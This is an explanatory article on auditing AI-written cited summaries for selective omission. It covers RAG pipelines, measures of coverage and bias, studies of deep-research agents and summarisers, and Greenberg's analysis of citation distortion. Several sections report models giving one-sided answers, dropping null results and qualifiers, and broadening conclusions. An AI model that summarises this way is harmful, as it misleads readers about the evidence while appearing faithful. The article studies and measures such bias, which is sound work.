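# Auditing AI summaries for selective omission of sources and findings

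## What is selective omission, and when does leaving something out become bias?

Selective omission means leaving out material evidence more often when it points one way than when it points the other. It can happen in any digest of evidence, from a newspaper report to a medical review. It has become a practical worry for cited summaries, the texts that a language model writes from source documents, with references to those documents. Chatbots with web search produce them, and so do "deep research" agents and the tools that hospitals use to condense patient records. A cited summary can name only real sources, describe each one correctly, and still leave its reader with the wrong idea, because the studies that disagreed are not in it. (Psychologists use the similar phrase "omission bias" for something else, the preference for harm by inaction over harm by action.)

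Language technologists have studied invented content, which they call hallucination, far more than missing content. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter found 96 papers from the field's 2025 ACL conference that mention "hallucination" and none that mention "omission". Rarity does not explain the gap, since clinicians who checked 147 AI-written chart summaries for Kahl and colleagues (2026) flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as a reason for building an omission detector. Omissions are probably just harder to check. Readers can look up a doubtful sentence, but an omitted fact leaves no text to inspect, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out.

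### How a cited summary is made, and where evidence drops out

Most summaries with citations come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes how deep research agents do this. The agent calls a search tool, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets. It fetches the text of some of those pages and keeps searching until it has a pool of evidence for the report. References are added during the writing or in a separate pass. Anthropic's research agent has a lead agent that plans, several subagents that search in parallel, and a subagent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

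Dividing the work among several agents adds a point at which findings can be left out. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, the agent that writes the report draws on a plan, one-page notes from researcher subagents and a numbered list of web addresses. If a subagent reads about a side effect and leaves it out of its notes, the writing agent never receives it.

Some evidence is missing from a summary because the agent never retrieved it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates evidence that the search tool cannot reach from evidence that the agent never searches for. For example, an agent that searches only for "drug prevents falls" has not searched for the drug's effects on the kidneys. This second kind of omission matters a good deal. With the search tool and document collection unchanged, giving the agent a running list of its open sub-questions cut missing-evidence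 failures on one set of multi-step questions from 382 to 234, although premature answers and refusals to answer increased.

The search engine can introduce bias before the model writes anything. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from those that Claude received. If two people ask the same question on different platforms, the models may start from different evidence.

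Even when the search finds a page, some of its content can be lost before it reaches the model. *TESSERA* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced individual pieces of evidence through a RAG system built on the English Wikipedia. The system converts each page to plain text, splits it into chunks, ranks them and passes the top three to the model. For 5,883 questions, the source page contained the answer, but the supporting passages arrived intact in only 59.5% of cases. Some of the rest had only changed format, so the true loss is smaller than that figure suggests. The conversion to plain text lost 1% of the relevant fragments from paragraphs, 16% of those from table cells and 44% of those from table captions.

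That unevenness could easily become a slant. Trial reports commonly state the main benefit in prose and list the side effects in a table. A converter that handles tables badly would lose harms more often than benefits, though nobody designed it to. This is an extrapolation, since Hua and colleagues worked with encyclopaedia questions, but it doesn't seem far-fetched.

AI systems do not cite most of the evidence they retrieve. In the real conversations that Amani and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek cited 34.1% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9%, ChatGPT 13.3% and Grok 1.8%. A low rate does not by itself show bias, since search results overlap and many are useless. An uncited page may also still have been used. Depending on the platform and the setting, between 14% and 53% of the claims in responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported by a page that the search returned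 but the response did not cite. The reference list therefore gives auditors a poor record of what the model retrieved.

An omission is hardest to spot when the summary does cite the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that had lost their limits, as when a finding about a stated share of one trial's patients becomes a finding about patients in general. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. The number rose to 80 when the prompt explicitly asked the model to avoid inaccuracies. The tests ended in March 2025, and even then the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, so the figures are weak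 evidence about current systems. The pattern to look for is still a summary that cites the right study and recognisably describes it, but omits the words that would have weakened the claim.

Auditors need to distinguish source-level omissions from within-source omissions. In a source-level omission, a relevant source is missing from the summary, either because the search failed to find it or because the model left it out. In a within-source omission, the summary cites a source but leaves out a finding or qualification that weakens the summary's message. An auditor can't tell from the summary alone whether the search missed a study or the model received it but left it out, and the two failures need different fixes. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore counts failures separately for retrieval, for fitting passages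 into the limited text the model receives, and for writing. Auditors need the system's logs to do the same.

### When an omission is a bias

Summaries have to leave things out, so not every omission is a fault. Across the 5,000 hospital admissions that Lin and colleagues studied, the clinicians' own summaries directly stated only about 6% of the sentences in the patients' notes, and 63.5% of the sentences in the notes were unrelated to anything in the summaries. (A language model matched the sentences, and it agreed only moderately with clinicians who labelled a sample.) Reiter adds that unimportant detail can make a text less useful. Lin and colleagues therefore count a missing sentence as an omission only if a clinician would probably have included its content and the AI summary does not cover it.

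That definition can identify gaps but not bias, because it doesn't separate favourable facts, which support the summary's main message, from adverse facts, which weaken it. The test for bias compares how often the summary keeps each kind, among facts of equal importance. A summary that keeps both at about the same rate is merely short, but one that keeps adverse facts less often is selective. The difference between the two rates is its selection gap.

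The comparison is between findings "of equal importance", so a summary can reasonably skip a 40-person pilot study and keep a 4,000-person trial, even if the pilot was the one with the bad news. The comparison is also between rates, not amounts of text. If nine good studies find that a drug works and one finds that it doesn't, a fair summary will be mostly positive, and giving the one negative study half the space would distort the evidence in the other direction. And since "less often" describes a tendency, and a single summary can be lopsided by chance, showing that a system is biased requires several summaries.

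Medical researchers apply much the same idea to the evidence behind their reviews. In *ROB-ME*, Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023) offer a tool for judging meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, when some of the evidence is missing. They consider a pooled result biased when the available evidence differs systematically from the missing evidence. They imagine a trial of steroid injections for shoulder pain in which strength improves but pain and function do not. The investigators might never publish the trial, which is source-level omission, or they might publish only the strength result, which is within-source omission. People make these omissions before any AI runs a search, and a summary that draws on the published record inherits both.

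Bias in this sense does not require intent. Cochrane, the organisation whose handbook guides many medical reviewers, defines bias as a systematic error in results or inferences, which can run in either direction, and does not mention motive. It says reporting bias arises when the nature and direction of findings influence whether they reach an audience. An operator who tells a model to promote a product and a converter that mangles tables can produce the same one-sided summary, which misleads the reader equally in both cases. The cause matters for fixing the system and deciding whom to blame.

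### Claims, facts and the inventory

An atomic claim is the smallest statement that a checker can mark true or false by itself. For example, "The drug reduced falls but injured some patients' kidneys" contains two atomic claims.

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Entailment often runs in only one direction. "Falls dropped by 30% among women over 80" entails "falls dropped among women over 80", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one. Similarly, a summary that says only "some studies noted side effects" does not entail that a study reported kidney injury, so a strict auditor would count the kidney injury as missing.

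For cited summaries, faithfulness measures precision, the share of a summary's claims that its sources support, and coverage measures recall, the share of the required facts that the summary states. A summary consisting of one true sentence about one study has perfect faithfulness but almost no coverage, so a faithfulness score cannot reveal selective omission.

Judging coverage requires a list of the material facts a summary should include, meaning facts whose absence could change what a reasonable reader concludes or decides. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), a set of test scenarios for one-sided communication, uses a similar standard and keeps a fact only if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. It also labels facts as favourable or adverse relative to that decision. This seems right, since drowsiness is a drawback in a hay fever tablet but the intended effect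 of a sleeping pill.

The evidence inventory is the auditor's own list of material facts, drawn up without looking at the summary. An auditor who reads the summary first risks taking its selection of facts for the natural one. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that it is practically impossible to draw up a definite list of the facts an answer ought to contain, so they fix a set of documents in advance and measure against those. An inventory is therefore tied to a stated set of sources, and somebody still has to decide which facts go on it. Karkehabadi and colleagues built a detector that tests whether a summary depends on a given fact, but even then the user has to choose the facts.

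### Ten studies of one drug

To illustrate these terms, suppose that ten equally large and equally well-run studies, A to J, test whether a drug prevents falls. Six find a benefit and four find none, and study C also reports kidney injury. The labels below are relative to the message that the drug is worth taking to prevent falls.

| Studies | Material facts | Favourable | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
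| A, B, D, E, F | The drug reduced falls (one fact per study) | 5 | 0 |
| C | The drug reduced falls; kidney injury occurred | 1 | 1 |
| G, H, I, J | The drug did not reduce falls (one fact per study) | 0 | 4 |
| Whole inventory | 11 facts | 6 | 5 |

The kidney injury is on the list because someone deciding whether to take the drug would want to know about it, even though it does not contradict the claim that the drug prevents falls. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, likewise says that readers need to know the harms as well as the benefits to make balanced decisions. The four null results are on the list because, as Cochrane tells its reviewers, studies without statistically significant results contribute as much to the total evidence as studies with them. Weighting the kidney injury the same as one study's result on falls is a simplification,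 and a real auditor might well give it more weight.

Suppose two AI summaries of this evidence are each four sentences long. Summary 1 accurately reports the benefits in A, B, C and D, and nothing else. Summary 2 accurately reports the main findings of A, B, G and H.

Every sentence in both summaries is true, and every reference is to a real study that supports the sentence citing it. Summary 1 omits six studies entirely, including all four that found no benefit, and it cites study C without mentioning the kidney injury. Readers can't tell from the text whether the search missed studies G to J or the model read them and left them out. Summary 2 omits study C entirely, so it doesn't mention the kidney injury either.

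## What have audits of AI systems found so far?

Auditors have mostly measured what they can count without an evidence inventory, such as whether an answer mentions both sides of a debate or which outlets it cites. Some of these counts show that evidence is missing, and a few show that the omissions favor one side. Others show only that models repeatedly cite the same few sources, which can happen without any slant.

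### One-sided answers from search and research tools

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested four web-search assistants and five deep research agents, all publicly available, on 303 questions. ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out both sides of public controversies, supplied 168 of the questions, and experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied the other 135. The ProCon questions are leading, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels.

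Browser scripts save each answer, its citations and its list of sources. A language model (GPT-5 by default) splits the answer into statements and marks each as relevant to the question or as filler. For debate questions, it also labels each statement as agreeing or disagreeing with the question's slant, or as neutral. Another tool downloads the text of the sources. It failed for about 15% of the addresses because of paywalls and dead pages, and calculations that needed the text excluded those sources.

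They then built two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. A cell in the citation matrix is 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the factual-support matrix is 1 if the source's text supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. A citation is false if its cell is 1 in the citation matrix but 0 in the support matrix. The reverse is a citation that the answer could have given but didn't.

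Most of the eight measures come from these grids. The right-hand column below shows the scores for the paper's worked example, an answer with seven statements and five sources.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 1 unless the answer has at least one statement on each side | 0 (three for, two against) |
| Overconfident answer | 1 if the answer is one-sided and its tone scores 5 out of 5 for confidence | 0 |
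| Relevant statements | Relevant statements ÷ all statements | 6/7 |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites ÷ listed sources | 0/5 |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 1/6 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that still support every supported statement ÷ listed sources | 3/5 |
| Citation accuracy | Cells with a 1 in both grids ÷ 1s in the citation matrix | 4/7 |
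| Citation thoroughness | Cells with a 1 in both grids ÷ 1s in the support matrix | 4/10 |

(The paper's printed formula for uncited sources has the cited ones on top, but its worked example counts the uncited ones.)

Citation thoroughness only concerns statements already in the answer, so despite its name it doesn't measure how much of the sources the answer covers. If a source reports kidney injury and the answer leaves it out, the injury has no row in either grid. Source necessity could even penalise a careful summary. When four trials support the same sentence, the measure counts one as necessary and the other three as redundant, although a reader weighing the evidence would want to know there were four.

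The results describe the products as they stood on 27 August 2025:

| System | Statements per answer | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
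| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

GPT-5 deep research had the best citations in the table and cited every source it listed. It still gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions, so good citation practice evidently doesn't ensure balance. Copilot was almost always one-sided but never rated overconfident, because that rating also requires a very confident tone, and a hedged answer can omit just as much as a confident one.

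Some of the other numbers may be unreliable. Perplexity's deep research answers contained about six citations each, and 58% of those were accurate, yet 97.5% of the relevant statements reportedly had no support in any listed source. That seems possible only if most of the accurate citations were attached to sentences that the model had marked as filler, but its instructions said that sentences with citations are almost never filler.

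A language model filled in the support matrix, which took about 80,000 separate judgements. Two people hired for the study made 100 of these judgements by hand, and the model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.62. If half of the pairs were truly supported and the model erred equally often in both directions, it would disagree with the humans on about 19 pairs in 100. That makes the matrix too unreliable for judging a single answer, though averages over hundreds of answers are less affected. The one-sidedness figures depend on the sorting of statements into for and against, not on this matrix. The reported human checks cover factual support and confidence of tone, but not that sorting.

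The bigger weakness is that one-sidedness is a yes/no test. An answer passes if it has at least one statement on each side, so one with 140 statements for a ban and one against passes just as an even split would, while an answer made up entirely of neutral statements fails. Longer answers are also more likely to include at least one opposing statement. If two systems each gave a random 1% of their statements to the other side, about 24% of answers would count as one-sided for a system that writes 142 statements per answer, like GPT-5 deep research, compared with about 79% for one that writes 24, like Gemini. Length can't fully explain the results, because Perplexity's web-search assistant wrote the longest answers of the search tools in the comparison and was still one-sided on over 83% of debate questions. Even so, the table doesn't rank the systems by how balanced their answers are.

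DeepTRACE found that answers to contested questions often omitted one side entirely, but its score doesn't record which side. One pair of examples in the paper suggests that the slant follows the user's wording. When asked why bottled water should be banned, GPT-5 deep research mostly gave reasons for a ban, and when asked why it should not be banned, it mostly gave reasons against one. This is probably the least surprising kind of slant, since each question asked for reasons on one side. It would still mislead someone who had taken the leading question from a headline and wanted to know whether a ban was a good idea.

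### Summaries that change the tone or lose the limits

When a model summarises a single text, an auditor can compare the summary with the original directly, without deciding what a balanced debate looks like. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) did this with news interviews and Amazon reviews in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. Another language model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the labels differed in 26.42% of cases. The researchers also looked for summaries that favour the start of a text, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning to compare each third of the original with the summary. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was closer to the first third than to the middle third by more than a set margin.

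Neither count shows whether a summary left out a fact, because a summary of a negative review can be labeled neutral if the model dropped a complaint or if it reworded the complaint politely. The preference for early text is closer to a measure of omission. It could slant a summary when the bad news comes late, as in a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism.

The summaries often changed the tone of the original, but not in a consistent direction, and the changes to product reviews did not favour the product. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks the changes down for four models. Added together, its figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo show that summaries of Amazon reviews became more positive in 7.9% of cases and more negative in 8.1%. Phi-3-mini, a small open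 model, mostly toned praise down, turning positive reviews into neutral summaries in 21.2% of cases.

In the study's best-known experiment, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. (The "32% more likely" in the paper's abstract is therefore a gap of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.) The researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries made that change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reversed summary can change what people decide, but weak evidence about the effect of a typical one. The models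 were also small or old even for 2025.

Peters and Chin-Yee offer a better test of direction, because they counted how often summaries became narrower than the original as well as how often they became broader. They counted a conclusion as broad if it referred to a whole category instead of a stated group, used the present tense where the study reported a past result, or recommended an action. In one of their examples, an abstract about the diabetes drug dulaglutide specified the doses, the 26-week period, and the other treatments the young patients were taking, and reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes. It omitted the null result on body mass index as well as the qualifiers, a clear within-source omission.

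Since only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion to narrow, against 80 with a restricted one to broaden, the fair comparison is between rates:

| Model and instruction | Restricted conclusions broadened | Broad conclusions narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, plain request | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4o, told to avoid inaccuracies | 61 of 80 (76%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
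| DeepSeek, plain request | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek, told to avoid inaccuracies | 67 of 80 (84%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain request | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to avoid inaccuracies | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

ChatGPT-4o's errors were clearly skewed in one direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet erred in both directions at about the same rate, so on this measure it was imprecise but not biased.

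Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but say that this remains untested. Operators therefore can't assume that asking for accuracy will keep the qualifiers in.

A summary can shorten a text without broadening its conclusions. The same study compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with those experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

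This is evidence of a consistent shift towards broader claims, which are not always more favourable. One summary broadened a null result just by dropping the past tense. It turned the finding that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats into a general statement that it does not. The counts therefore overstate how often a fact disappeared, and they don't separate favourable facts from adverse ones.

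### Which sources a model chooses

All of those summaries started from a text that someone else had picked. A research agent also decides what to cite, and Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied that decision separately in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a large one. Each of 120 prompts showed the model 30 randomly chosen papers and asked for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts, so that a model could not just pick famous work.

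Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concentrated their citations. The twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, compared with 15.6% when a program chose at random from the same panels of papers. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, though the prompts had included each of those papers about 30 times. If a paper had a one-in-three chance of being cited each time, the probability of it never being cited in 30 appearances would be about five in a million.

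The models also largely favoured the same papers, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. Asking a second chatbot may therefore fail to reveal an omission. Even the best mixture of the eleven models left 55% of the excess concentration in place.

It is unclear whether the neglected papers are just worse. Eight experts did the same task on 53 of the panels, and their pooled choices looked random, with the top twelve papers receiving 18.9% of citations against 18.7% expected by chance. However, one person did 41 of those 53 panels, so this is a thin sample of expert opinion. Random-looking choices also don't prove that the papers were equally good. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models share a sensible judgement about what makes a paper worth citing.

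Nobody sorted the 120 papers by their findings, so the study shows that the models' selection was narrow but not whether it was slanted. If the models' shared preference disfavoured null results, it would become a selection gap, but that needs a separate test. In pilot runs without the ten-citation limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from chance. The preference was visible only under the limit, which suggests that auditors should test summaries at the length people request.

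Why a paper is cited may matter as much as which paper is cited. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 language-technology conferences and removed the sentences containing citations, one at a time. Six models received the sentences on either side and wrote a replacement, citing the same number of papers from memory. A separate model then labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or merely mentioning it.

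Contrasting citations made up 19.3% of citations in the human sentences and 10.7% to 17.2% in the models' sentences. Where a human had written a contrasting sentence, the model wrote a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases, while the opposite switch happened in only 3.6% to 7.6%. In one passage, the human authors had noted studies in which language models failed to use an understanding of other minds in practice. GPT-5.1 instead cited a different paper and wrote that language models can show such an understanding.

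The models had to guess the missing sentences, and a cautious guesser would favour neutral citations. Caution can't fully explain the shortage of contrasting citations, though, because five of the six models also wrote more supporting citations than the humans did. The way the labelling model classified sentences doesn't fully explain it either. When three people labelled a sample, the contrasting share still fell from 26% in the originals to 18% in GPT-5.1's versions. Live web search made little difference. On a subset of 599 sentences, chosen so that a third of the human ones were contrasting, GPT-5.1 produced 10.9% contrasting citations from memory and 10.2% with search.

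The finding of fewer contrasting citations is consistent, but it is not quite a measure of selective omission. Liu and colleagues count a citation as contrasting if the cited work reports a contradictory finding, but also if it is a rival method or a weaker baseline. A sentence saying that earlier methods were slow, for example, criticizes those methods and makes the paper that contains it look better. A text with fewer contrasting citations may therefore express less disagreement but include just as many facts that count against its author's message. The models also weren't given a fixed set of documents, so there is no list of evidence that they read and left out.

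In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) built 1,340 questions about news events from 2024 and gave five models two articles for each, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Human raters checked 50 of the pairs and found the two articles equally relevant in 94% of them. The researchers then subtracted the number of citations to right-leaning outlets from the number to left-leaning outlets and divided by the total, so a score of zero means an even split.

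All five models leaned left, with scores from 4.97% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 10.64% for the larger one. Even the highest score is a modest tilt, equal to about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones. Conventional search algorithms that ranked the same pairs showed much smaller preferences, some left and some right.

The cause was mostly the outlet's name. Most of the preference disappeared when the researchers deleted the names, and it reversed almost completely when they swapped the names between the two articles. GPT-4o could identify an outlet's politics from its name 99.8% of the time but an article's politics from its text only 63.6% of the time. A name signals both politics and reputation, so the swap doesn't show which of the two the models were responding to. Deleting the names is an unattractive fix because they also help models avoid unreliable sources.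 Telling the models to keep their answers and citations unbiased made the bias worse in nearly all cases, just as Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy had the opposite of its intended effect.

Of the studies that look at source choice, this one comes closest to showing that a model omits sources in a consistent direction, because the model had both articles and more often left the right-leaning one uncited. It is less clear whether readers missed any facts, since both articles covered the same event and could answer the question.

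Deployed search products show a much larger imbalance. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), right-leaning outlets received 0.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 0.8% from Google's and 1.2% from Perplexity's. Outlets near the political centre received most of the rest, between 73% and 85%. These shares show narrow selection, but they can't establish omission without a count of the relevant right-leaning articles that each search returned. The models that Dai and colleagues tested gave right-leaning outlets about 45% of citations when they had a matched article from each side. That preference is probably too small to push the share down to 1%, so much of the imbalance may arise earlier, in what the search engine returns. Checking this would require records of the retrieved pages, like those in the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected.

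## What can auditors learn from citation distortion in science?

Few of the audits described so far could compare the sources a model cited with all the sources it might have cited, grouped by finding. Citation researchers have made that comparison for human authors since the 1980s. They choose a question, collect the studies that address it, classify them by result and count how often other authors cite each one. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for one belief about a muscle disease. He also named the distortions he found, and most of them have a close counterpart in AI summaries.

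### One belief about a muscle disease

Inclusion body myositis slowly weakens the muscles. Many specialists believed that β amyloid, a protein that injures the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg, a neurologist, traced how people had used references to support this belief, but did not test it in a laboratory.

Greenberg's searches of PubMed, a large index of medical papers, found 766 candidate papers, and 242 of them made statements about β amyloid or its precursors in this disease. He extracted each statement along with its references, which gave him 675 citations from one paper to another. Based on how each statement treated the belief, he classed 636 citations as supportive, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

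The most important comparison is among ten papers that reported relevant experiments on patients' muscle. Four supported the belief, and six contained results that weakened or refuted it. Other authors cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94% of those citations went to the four supportive papers. On average, each supportive paper received about 50 citations and each critical paper about two.

The supportive papers were not obviously better than the critical ones. All four came from the same laboratory, and they lacked figures on how many muscle fibres contained the protein. Three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in the other seven, in biopsy sections that typically contain thousands. Two of the other critical papers came from the group behind the four supportive ones, so authors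 were not just avoiding a rival laboratory. The group never cited one of those two papers again, although it cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times.

The pattern was just as strong in 17 papers about animal and cell-culture models of the disease: 31 of their 32 citations to the ten papers went to the supportive four. These models are useful only if patients' muscles contain abnormal amounts of the protein, so the researchers had a reason to prefer the supportive data.

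Authors left out the critical results, though nobody had published a rebuttal of them, and by Greenberg's account no review article mentioned them. An auditor who judged the evidence by citations would see 94% of all 675 supporting the belief, even though the original experiments came from four papers for it and six against. An AI summary that reflected the literature's emphasis would have been badly one-sided, and an evidence inventory compiled from review articles wouldn't have exposed the problem. The inventory should list original findings, however rarely other authors mention them.

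Greenberg also ran a simulation to see whether the missing citations could explain why the belief prevailed. He scored each paper's authority with a method like those search engines use, which gives a high score to papers that many well-connected papers cite. The ten top-scoring papers all treated the belief as true. He then altered the network so that every statement supporting the belief also cited any critical papers of equivalent content available at the time. Five of the six critical papers now ranked as authorities alongside the supportive ones.

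Adding citations was bound to raise the score, because the score depends entirely on them. Still, the simulation shows that neglect alone was enough to keep the critical papers obscure. It doesn't show that the belief was false, and Greenberg doesn't claim that it was. For an AI summary, the equivalent test would be to put the omitted studies back and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Five distortions and their counterparts

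The table lists Greenberg's main categories and shows what each would look like in an AI summary of the ten falls studies from the first section. Studies A to F found a benefit, and G to J did not.

| Distortion | Greenberg's example | Counterpart in an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias: systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim | 94% of citations to the ten data papers went to the supportive four | The summary cites A to D and none of the studies that found no benefit |
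| Citation diversion: citing a source but changing its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirming the belief, though it found the protein in only a few fibres of two patients and in none from three others | The summary cites study G, which found no benefit, as further confirmation |
| Amplification: adding citations that bring no new data | 95% of all chains of citations ran through four reviews by one research group | The summary cites a press release, a blog post and a review that all rest on study A |
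| Dead-end citation: citing a source that doesn't address the point | Nine of 37 citations for the idea that the protein appears before other damage led to papers with nothing on timing | The summary cites study D for long-term safety, which D never measured |
| Transmutation: turning a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | One paper said deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the statement that they come first | Study E's authors suggest how the drug might work, and the summary states it as known |

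Citation bias is source-level omission. Diversion and transmutation usually involve within-source omission, since the summary leaves out words from the original, such as "few fibres" or "may". An auditor can find these two distortions by reading the cited source. Dead-end citations are probably the easiest to catch, because the source contains nothing on the point.

Amplification is harder to notice because each citation may be accurate. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations in Greenberg's network grew sevenfold, but the number of citation chains between papers grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Most of that growth came from papers that cited reviews and were then cited by other papers, without any new experiments. A web search could easily produce the same effect, because dozens of pages may describe a single trial. To detect it, an auditor has to trace each cited page back to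 its data and count the distinct studies. DeepTRACE's measure of source necessity can't detect it because it doesn't distinguish four independent trials from four accounts of the same trial.

Greenberg suspects an information cascade, in which people gain more by going along with the prevailing view than by acting on their own information. He doesn't assume that the authors were dishonest. Many may never have seen the critical data, and researchers who find nothing have little reason to keep writing about the subject.

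### What quotation checks miss

A larger body of research tests whether a cited source supports the statement that cites it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 of these studies, covering 32,074 quotations, meaning any statements an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% seriously misrepresent the source. They found no improvement since the 1980s. Results vary widely between studies, so a new one might plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

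Baethge and Jergas put the error rate at 25.4% in their 2015 review and 16.9% in their newer one, but the drop reflects a change of method. Many of the older studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references checked, although authors often cite the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new calculation to the studies in the old review, they got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, made a similar correction and got 14.5%. Auditors of AI summaries need to state which rate they are using. If a summary cites ten sources 16 times and gets three of those citations wrong, the error rate is 19% when divided by citations but 30% when divided by sources.

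Some of these errors are within-source omissions. In one of Mogull's examples, a study found no link between serum retinol (a form of vitamin A in the blood) and breast cancer, but an author citing it reported no link with cancer. Mogull classes this as a minor error because it stays fairly close to the source. Anyone auditing for bias should be warier of that label, because a lost qualifier can be a material fact. A system that makes many small errors in one direction could also mislead readers more than one that makes a few large errors at random. The pooled rates don't separate errors that strengthen a claim from errors that weaken it.

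Baethge and Jergas point out that none of the 46 studies measured whether a quotation was missing where one was due. Quotation checking can't find source-level omission because it starts from the citations that are present. A checker working through Greenberg's network would have flagged the three diversions. The checker would also have passed all of the roughly 200 citations to the four supportive papers if they described those papers correctly, and would not have found the neglect of the other six.

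### How strongly authors favour positive results

Researchers measure that neglect by comparing how often authors cite studies with different results. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 such investigations. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors said they found support for their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence of bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

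In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche complains that the review missed two of his studies, both with "reference bias" in their titles. A later survey by Lund, Lie and colleagues, *Citation Biases and Citation-Boosting Strategies*, covers 165 studies of what makes health research more cited, including 77 about citation bias. It lists the factors but leaves pooling the results to future meta-analyses. Lund and colleagues suspect that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published. If so, the ratios of 1.6 and 2.7 are probably somewhat too high.

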